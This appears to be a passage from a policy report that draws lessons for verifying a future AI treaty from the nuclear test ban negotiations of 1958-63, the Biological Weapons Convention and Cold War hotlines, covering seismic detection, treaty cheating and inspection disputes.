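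The experts found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect, because these produce sound waves and radioactive debris that travel a long way. A deep underground explosion is detectable only because it shakes the ground, as earthquakes also do. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them.

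The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate on site.

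The Soviet scientists conceded more than the West had expected. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by the CIA scientist Scoville, lists three political concessions: foreign observers on flights over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 posts inside the country, and the principle of inspection. Some Americans had suspected that Moscow wanted to test in secret while the West held back. They changed their minds, partly because the Soviet side kept pressing for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. But the experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one to follow automatically from any suspicious event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

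Their report called "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible. According to Physics Today, the experts had extrapolated from a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. The report stated its limits, but these were easily lost in retelling. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* told newspaper readers that the scientists had decided it was technically possible to supervise a ban.

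### Two corrections in the opposite direction

American scientists carried out more underground tests in Nevada that October, in a series called Hardtack II. Only two of the eight explosions produced useful seismic data, but the data suggested that first movements were harder to read than the experts had assumed, and that many more earthquakes resembled a given explosion. On 5 January 1959 the Americans told Tsarapkin that the planned network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The experts' report had given a figure of 20 to 100.

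Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, then worked out how to muffle a test. In a large enough cavity, the explosion would not crush the surrounding rock, which would spring back and transmit a signal up to 300 times weaker. A panel of American scientists thought a cavity would more likely reduce the apparent size of an explosion tenfold, so that 50 kilotons would look like five. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. The physicist Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with Latter, recalled that they seemed stunned to be suspected of cheating on such a scale. Their anger was understandable, but nobody should rely on a monitoring system until someone has tried to defeat it. The method also proved harder in practice, and by 1965 the Americans had spent over $3.2 million on a cavity for a small test without starting to dig it.

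The gloomy estimates of 1959 turned out to be further from the truth than the hopeful one of 1958. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists put the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could pass for a five-kiloton explosion at about zero a year. Romney had said 100 to 500. One of his errors concerned the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, m. In 1959 he apparently used

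m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y,

by which magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave roughly 10 kilotons for the Nevada site. At the main Soviet site, where the formula is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, the same magnitude means only 2.5 kilotons.

This mattered because in February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold. If they had concluded that treaty, it would have restricted Soviet testing much more tightly than American testing without either government knowing it.

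By late 1959 the scientists no longer agreed even on how to interpret the data. The Soviet side dismissed the seismic data from the American Hardtack tests because the seismometers were not the model specified in Geneva. A second technical meeting ended in December 1959 with separate Soviet, British and American annexes to its report.

### A halt without inspectors

The three governments stopped testing in 1958 without signing an agreement. In August Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from 31 October, when formal negotiations would begin, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Both sides rushed to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two devices after it, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower (1958) complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* but did not resume American tests.

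The following August, the Americans and British extended the halt to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, according to Time. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. France, which had not promised to halt testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

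McDonnell (2023) finds in *Working with the Adversary* that the testing halt lasted while both governments cared more about a permanent ban than about blaming each other for not getting one. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. The Americans had come closer to breaking the halt, since Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. But Khrushchev was threatening the Western powers' access to Berlin, and at Vienna in June 1961 he refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the question was how to break off the negotiations "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

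The Soviet Union resumed testing first, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploding a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest explosion anyone had ever set off.

### A trap or a cheap delay

In a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy described the testing halt as a trap. He said the Soviet Union had prepared tests in secret for months while the West negotiated in good faith, and that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He argued that an open society could not prepare in secret in the same way, because good scientists will not stay focused on an experiment that may never take place. The American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. A panel under Bethe found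 that the Soviet tests had brought large gains, and that much of the early research for them dated from the halt.

The facts also fit a milder reading, in which Moscow kept to the halt for more than two years and then decided to abandon it. Scoville, quoted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, thought that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics for testing only since the spring of 1961. Design work had gone on since 1958, but nobody had promised to stop it, and Eisenhower had said publicly that American laboratories would continue theirs too. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would abandon a halt openly rather than risk being caught breaking one.

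The halt also seems to have done the United States little harm. Eisenhower's science advisers had concluded in 1958 that a lasting halt would be greatly to the country's technical advantage because it would preserve the American lead, according to a history of their committee in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Kennedy conceded that the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority. But the halt delayed tests more than it prevented them, and the world's nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year.

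The evidence better supports the milder reading, but Kennedy was right that the United States was not ready to resume testing. It managed a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Kennedy was probably wrong that staying ready was impossible, since in 1963 he agreed to keep the facilities for atmospheric tests available.

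The lost trust delayed an agreement. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space, with an uninspected halt underground until the parties agreed on controls. The West refused, but 20 months later it signed essentially the same treaty without the underground halt. Kennedy still used short pauses. In January 1963 he postponed tests in Nevada for the duration of a round of talks, but ruled out another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963).

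### Seven inspections or three

The permanent ban depended on how often foreigners could visit the site of a suspicious tremor in the Soviet Union.

| Period | American figure per year | Soviet figure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | None named |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20, then "fewer" | 0 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

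The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained in a letter, sent as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), that the United States wanted to inspect one in five unexplained events. That meant 12 inspections a year if there were 60 events, as Soviet scientists claimed, or 20 if there were 100. When new research reduced the number of unexplained events, the Americans could ask for fewer inspections. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits a year only to get an agreement. Because his figure was not based on seismology, neither side could persuade the other with better data.

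The difference between three and seven inspections was significant, whether a country held one secret test or several. Suppose that 12 earthquakes a year remain unexplained, a country secretly holds one test, and inspectors choose among the 13 events at random. Seven inspections would include the test 54 per cent of the time, and three would include it 23 per cent of the time. If the country held four tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 93 per cent with seven inspections and 61 per cent with three. The chance of detecting a test would be lower under both proposals, because these figures assume that inspectors would recognise a test site when they reached it. Scoville expected that to be very difficult, and thought a team might have to drill hundreds of feet to find proof.

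A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Khrushchev believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. According to Dean, the Soviet deputy foreign minister reminded him that Dean had once spoken of a "small" number. Each side had evidently interpreted the word differently. Khrushchev may well have thought that he had met an American offer and that the Americans had then tripled the number.

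Verification only partly explains why the talks failed to reach a complete ban, although *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives it as the reason. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow.

### The Pugwash scientists and their black boxes

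Unofficial talks produced the one new idea in this dispute. The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes a meeting in London in September 1962 at which three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the idea within weeks and offered three sites.

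American officials were less enthusiastic. Khrushchev thought the boxes were a British proposal that Washington had accepted, while Kennedy had heard that they were a Soviet one. Kennedy pointed out that none of the American signatories spoke for the government or was a seismologist. He also objected that the sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, where the boxes would have been most useful for ruling out earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites, so the idea did start a technical negotiation.

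British Pugwash (2025) says that the meeting and the discussions after it influenced the 1963 treaty. Any influence was indirect, because the treaty does not provide for black boxes. The Soviet Union also became more flexible just after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both leaders, so the effects of the discussions and the crisis are hard to separate.

### A ban on what each side could see

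The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower had suggested something similar in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it because testing would continue underground. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban on 3 September 1961, and the Soviet Union exploded its next bomb a day later, according to a chronology in ICAAD's archive. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban without an underground moratorium. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later.

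The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It provides for no inspectors, because each side expected to detect violations with its own instruments from outside the other's territory. A Pentagon official had told the Senate a year before the treaty that tests in space or in inland waters would be hard to detect, but both governments accepted that gap.

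The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border. Both countries broke that rule at times but largely avoided criticizing each other in public, according to the National Security Archive (2013). They could detect these breaches, but neither wanted to raise them as a dispute.

Kennedy told television viewers that the treaty would not end the danger of war, and it did not end the arms race. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The American military had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of its support. But fallout decreased greatly, and Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, judge that the treaty can be seen as a major public health success. The treaty clearly changed where governments tested, which is more than Downs, Rocke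 and Barsoom would expect of an easy promise.

Negotiations stopped in January 1962, after the Soviet tests, but resumed in March and survived the Cuban missile crisis. In the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington.

### The network that came later

The dispute over Hardtack led the American government to spend more on seismology. National funding had been about $0.7 million a year, and in 1959 the government's advisers recommended about $18 million for improvements alone. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, which also helped geologists understand how continents move.

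Seismologists then found a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes than the direction of the first movement. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong deep waves, the earthquake's waves along the Earth's surface are, on average, more than six times as large. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They got much of their practice by observing the underground tests that the treaty permitted.

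Advocates of early work on AI verification are right that the test ban talks stimulated research, but governments did not adopt the text of a complete ban until 1996, a quarter of a century after the science was ready. They adopted it together with a network of 170 seismic stations, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### What carries over to AI

Negotiators of an AI treaty are likely to face the same temptation to base it on one or two experiments. The 1958 estimate rested on one underground explosion and the 1959 correction on two more, and both underrated what the planned network could have done, though the experts did trust the first movement of the ground too much, which proved a very unreliable guide. Estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient are at least as uncertain, so a treaty would need a procedure for changing its numbers. It would also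 help to separate scientists' estimates of how often a monitoring system would miss a violation from politicians' decisions about how many misses they can accept.

Each improvement in seismometers made it harder to cheat on a test ban, because a five-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock shakes the ground as strongly today as it did in 1958. A training run has no such fixed signal, and the chips and power needed for a given result keep falling, so five years of talks might leave AI inspectors further behind. Seismometers also gave inspectors a list of suspicious places to visit, whereas a secret training run may produce no event to investigate.

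A partial ban on AI work that is visible from outside, such as building the largest data centres, would resemble the 1963 test ban. Developers would have reason to move their work to smaller or more scattered sites, much as weapon designers moved their tests underground. The 1963 ban was worth having even though testing continued, because the visible tests it banned caused fallout. It is less clear what harm an AI ban would remove if training only moved to other sites.

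An unverified pause in AI would also fail differently from the testing moratorium that ended in 1961. Everyone learned of the Soviet resumption at once, but a company could restart a training run without anyone abroad noticing. Its rivals could probably restart faster than the American weapons laboratories did, since their chips and engineers would have stayed busy serving customers, but they would find it harder to know when to restart than to do it.

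## The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspection

The 1963 test ban left out the explosions that neither side could reliably detect. In 1972 the same three governments, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons completely even though it provides no inspectors to check compliance. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it essentially a gentleman's agreement "with diplomatic trappings".

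### Why the negotiators accepted a ban they could not check

A 1925 protocol banned the use of germs in war but let countries make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed banning the possession of biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because armies valued chemical weapons more and a treaty on both would take much longer. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both until March 1971. A British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a country had used germs in war, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the text they agreed on.

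President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could spread an infectious cloud over a very large area. But germs take days to act, the wind can carry them back to the army that released them, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons instead. Nixon's advisers also saw that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones.

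Fred Iklé, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1974 that compliance would be hard to verify but that biological weapons were of doubtful military use. The United States therefore expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated, and it had already decided to do everything the treaty required.

### What the treaty bans, and how a member can complain

The treaty defines what it bans by purpose, not by a list of germs. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's newsletter from the treaty's meetings, calls this the general purpose criterion. It lets a vaccine company grow anthrax and an army keep a little to test gas masks. It also covers pathogens that nobody has yet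 discovered, so the ban still applied when genetic engineering arrived a year after the signing. The drawback is that an inspector, if there were one, would have to judge what the germs were for.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. All members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China can each veto one. The countries best able to run a large secret programme could therefore block an investigation into it.

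No state lodged a complaint under the convention for half a century. Russia lodged the first in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and did make some medicines. Its main task was to apply modern genetics to weapons. Biopreparat's scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and a centre in Siberia worked on smallpox after doctors had eradicated the disease. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories.

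Western governments knew little of this until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He told Congress in 1999 that more than 60,000 people had worked in the programme and that it had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax.

Alibek, as a defector, had reasons to make his knowledge sound important. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed many former Soviet scientists for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), confirm that the Soviet programme was the largest ever, but emphasise factories ready to start production in wartime more than standing stocks. Physical evidence supports some of Alibek's account. In 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent, American officials visited a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk and found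 ten 20,000-litre fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). Satellites had photographed the site for years, but a very large biological weapons factory looks much like a pharmaceutical factory of the same size.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, some of it sold illegally, and counted 96 cases and 64 deaths. Reports reached the West through émigrés. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. The Soviet government again blamed infected meat. The United States publicly accused it of a probable breach of the treaty but never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

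The story lasted more than a decade. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, found it plausible. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue from the autopsies. In 1993 they published findings from 42 victims, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

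Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed the victims' families about where each person had been in early April, and the team mapped the answers. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) reports that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, starting at a military laboratory. Further along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. The team counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused them.

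Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the accident happened. As president of Russia, he told President Bush in early 1992 that the weapons programme existed, banned it by decree in April, and said in a newspaper interview in May that the military had caused the outbreak. Investigators gained access thirteen years after the accident, and only because the Soviet state had collapsed.

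Without inspectors, it was hard to tell a sound accusation from a weak one. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with poisons known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists later found that the yellow spots collected as evidence were largely bee droppings. The American government has never withdrawn the charge, but people who had seen that evidence discredited had some reason to doubt its correct accusation about Sverdlovsk.

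### Why Moscow cheated

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that the military had opposed the treaty, then told the diplomats to sign because, without international controls, nobody would know if the country broke it. If so, the lack of inspection made the Soviet Union willing to sign the treaty but also tempted it to cheat. Scientists also had a motive, because weapons work brought money for genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind in the field.

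Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Nixon's renunciation struck them as too generous to be real, and American industry could have restarted production quickly. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had made matters worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued. Nobody has shown, however, that the false report caused the Soviet expansion.

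Alibek says he believed the United States had a biological weapons programme until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet team visiting American sites and found abandoned buildings and ordinary medical research. According to his memoir, *Biohazard*, Moscow still wanted the team to report that it had found evidence of weapons work. The visits convinced Alibek, a well-informed official, but not superiors who had other reasons for keeping the Soviet programme.

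### Declarations and visits

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Nobody checks these declarations, which are called confidence-building measures. In 2010 only 72 of the 163 members (about 44 per cent) submitted one, and participation reached about half only in the early 2020s. The Soviet Union took part from the start while hiding its weapons programme. In its 1992 declaration, Russia admitted to offensive work since 1946 but left a great deal out.

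After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet leadership in May 1990. Their governments kept the complaint secret because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev or endanger other arms agreements. The complaint led to visits, and in January 1991 a Western team went to four Biopreparat sites. At one, the team found a steel chamber with dents in the walls, apparently from exploding small bombs. Their hosts said workmen had made the dents with hammers, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

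In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a trilateral process that let each side visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow. Western experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts then visited three in America and one in Britain. One of the American sites was a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built in the Second World War to make anthrax weapons and Pfizer had used to make antibiotics.

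The military visits never took place. Russia demanded equal access to American and British military laboratories, also wanted to see sites in other countries, and would not open its own main military laboratories. Drug companies disliked showing their factories to foreign officials. The process had petered out by about 1996, and David Kelly, a British inspector on the Western team, later blamed the failure partly on the lack of agreed rules for military sites. The conflict between transparency and security, which also makes AI inspections difficult, arose here even though the governments had already signed the ban and Russia had admitted breaking it.

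### The inspection protocol of 2001

From 1995 a group open to all members negotiated a legally binding protocol. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and any member could have demanded an investigation of a suspected site or outbreak. The chairman's text of March 2001 was about 200 pages long.

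The United States rejected the draft verification protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to catch a violator and would put American defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. American officials also feared that it would weaken export controls. At the treaty's review conference that December, they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned without agreement.

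Each objection had some merit. Random visits to declared sites would rarely have exposed an undeclared one, and the United States had more biotechnology to protect than any other country. But supporters wanted visits to make cheating harder and to give innocent countries a way to answer an accusation, and had never claimed that they would catch every cheat. In early September 2001, about six weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily terrorists might do it. The officials responsible considered this legal defensive research, but a rival government with only the treaty's text to go on might reasonably have disagreed.

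Stronger inspections helped expose Iraq's germ weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with powers that no government would normally accept spent four years looking for them. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Confronted with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After a senior official defected the next month, it also admitted to having weapons.

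### A working group with five days left

Members reopened the subject of verification in 2022, when they gave a working group four years to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. By late August 2026 the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) by CBW Events. But the group decides by consensus, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological equipment. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December.

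Even if the current talks succeed, they would not bring inspectors. The delegates agree that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events reports that in February the United States wanted to limit those discussions to the ban itself and the duty to destroy old stocks, while many others wanted a wider scope. The delegates also disagree on whether every measure would have to be legally binding.

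One determined member can stop the forum from working. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the December 2025 annual meeting had to close on its first day after Russia raised procedural objections. Russia had made the same objections in the two previous years. In August, Russia and Iran were again the main objectors, though the United States also held up several paragraphs. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" if the December session fails.

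What members learn is also sometimes lost. Diplomats received training in scientific advice before the 2022 conference, but most had moved to other posts by February 2026, and Guthrie could see the loss in the debate. In August the delegates found that the English version of a 2011 text asked members to report "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years, although the versions in the other five official languages were correct.

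### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification for 24 years, so the proposal surprised almost everyone who follows the treaty. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

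*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that the passage promising a verification system took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that neither the White House nor the State Department issued a paper to explain it. A month after the speech, the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", which is vaguer than the original promise.

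American officials presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), the event's flyer, listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph, but did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain other countries' confidence in it.

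Little seems to have followed. When the working group met in August 2026, it had received only one working paper, from Iran. The White House may not have the staff to develop a proposal. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, says that a biosecurity team of about 30 under Biden had been replaced by a handful of people, including a junior fellow without access to classified information. In September Trump told the General Assembly that international regulation of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. But other countries seem unlikely to trust an American verification system without some say in how it works.

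The idea has some technical value, because software could compare trade records, scientific papers and declarations much faster than the treaty's small staff can, and might flag something like Iraq's 39 tonnes of nutrients. But it could not show what was happening inside a closed laboratory, and Fluegel finds no expert who thinks AI alone could fill the gap in verification. Fluegel still wanted diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening, whatever the idea's technical merits. That was sensible advice in December 2025, although he already thought the opening was closing.

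### False reassurance or a useful norm

On the harsher reading, the treaty gave a violator cover. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries and attended the review conferences while Biopreparat grew. Because Biopreparat also made vaccines, it could use the treaty's exemption for peaceful work as cover. One of the depositaries held the world's largest arsenal of biological weapons for the first 17 years that the convention was in force, though it is often described as the first treaty to abolish an entire class of weapons.

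But the damage from false reassurance is easy to exaggerate. Britain gave up its biological weapons in the 1950s and the United States in 1969, both before the treaty, so neither disarmed because it trusted the Soviet Union to comply. The Soviet programme also predated the treaty and might well have expanded without it. Western armies may have spent too little on vaccines and detectors, but this is hard to measure, partly because nobody ever used the Soviet weapons against them.

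A more favorable reading is that the treaty set a norm. Guthrie writes that biological weapons did not become widespread, though many people had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, calls it the world's "foundational norm" against them but regrets that it has no formal verification. No government today admits to having biological weapons, whereas several boast of their nuclear weapons.

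Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument applies here too, since most members probably never wanted germ weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes them as easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use. The norm also failed to stop some countries that did want them. South Africa, a member since 1975, ran a secret programme in the 1980s. American officials said that the number of countries with programmes had risen from four in 1972 to about ten by 1989, and the United States now accuses Russia and North Korea of having germ weapons programmes. Nobody has verified that most members have complied.

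The best evidence that the norm mattered is how the Soviet programme ended. When the two ambassadors went to the Kremlin in 1990, they could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its word, and the visits and Yeltsin's decree followed. Without the treaty, they could only have objected to the weapons themselves. A defector and the Soviet collapse were the main reasons the programme ended, but the treaty gave the complaint a legal basis. It was probably worth signing, mainly because the Western signatories gave up so little.

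### Why biology is closer to AI than missiles are

Biological equipment is harder to monitor than missiles because it has many uses. A missile has only one, and satellites can count the silos. Lewis notes that early arms controllers considered restricting breweries because their tanks can also grow germs, and the plant in Indiana shows how little people can tell about a building's use from the building itself. Data centres pose the same problem, since the chips that answer customers' questions can also train a model.

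Guessing from outside what a facility makes can be dangerous. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with missiles, partly because of a soil sample. Lewis presents this as a mistake about biological weapons, but the US government suspected the factory of making an ingredient of nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. The government never gave the public convincing proof.

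The quantity of bacteria a country holds is also a poor guide to how much it could produce. Bacteria that double every half hour double 20 times in ten hours, multiplying about a millionfold, so with enough nutrients a milligram could become a kilogram overnight. A country can destroy its stocks, keep a few vials and start again. A trained AI model is similar, because anyone who has the file can copy it. In both fields, private companies own much of what an inspector would need to see. In biology, their objections helped to defeat both the trilateral visits and the protocol.

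Frontier AI is still easier to monitor than biology in one way, because a developer who wants 145,000 chips has to buy them from very few manufacturers, while growing anthrax doesn't take equipment in such quantities. Inspectors could look for suspicious purchases, as they did in Iraq. But this advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

The two fields also suggest a choice between wording a commitment as a ban based on purpose and wording it as a cap on compute. A purpose-based ban, like the general purpose criterion, can last for decades without amendment, but nobody can check it by counting. Compute can be counted, but negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. Gao Wen's proposal to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals falls somewhere between the two and has some of the difficulties of both.

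The main reason for accepting an uninspected treaty in 1972 does not apply to AI. Nixon had decided that the United States was better off without germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, and he had nuclear weapons if he was wrong. Trump and Xi both want the most capable AI models for their own countries, so if one side secretly broke a promise to hold back, it would harm the other much more than a breach of the 1972 treaty would.

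## Naval incident talks and military hotlines

Governments can also agree on how to warn each other, or on how their armed forces should behave when they meet, without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed a naval agreement in 1972, and both kept working during some of the worst years of the Cold War. The United States and China have had similar military channels since 1998, but China has suspended them or left calls unanswered several times.

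### A teleprinter line for two leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's letters while embassies encoded, sent and translated them. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had his message read out on Moscow radio to save time. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when the game theorist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor suggested it to American officials. Negotiations over the line stalled until the missile crisis showed why the two leaders needed it.

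The hotline's designers chose teleprinters over telephones because leaders who had to write would have more time to think, and translators would make fewer mistakes. Each side wrote in its own language. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit in reserve. Operators have tested the line every hour since, often by sending passages of literature, so someone is always at the other end.

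The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it doesn't require the leader to reply. It also doesn't define an emergency, because the United States thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list every case in advance, according to the Federation's *Hot Line Agreements*. Two leaders could judge for themselves what counted as an emergency, but an AI incident channel would depend on many officials and companies, so its rules would have to be more definite.

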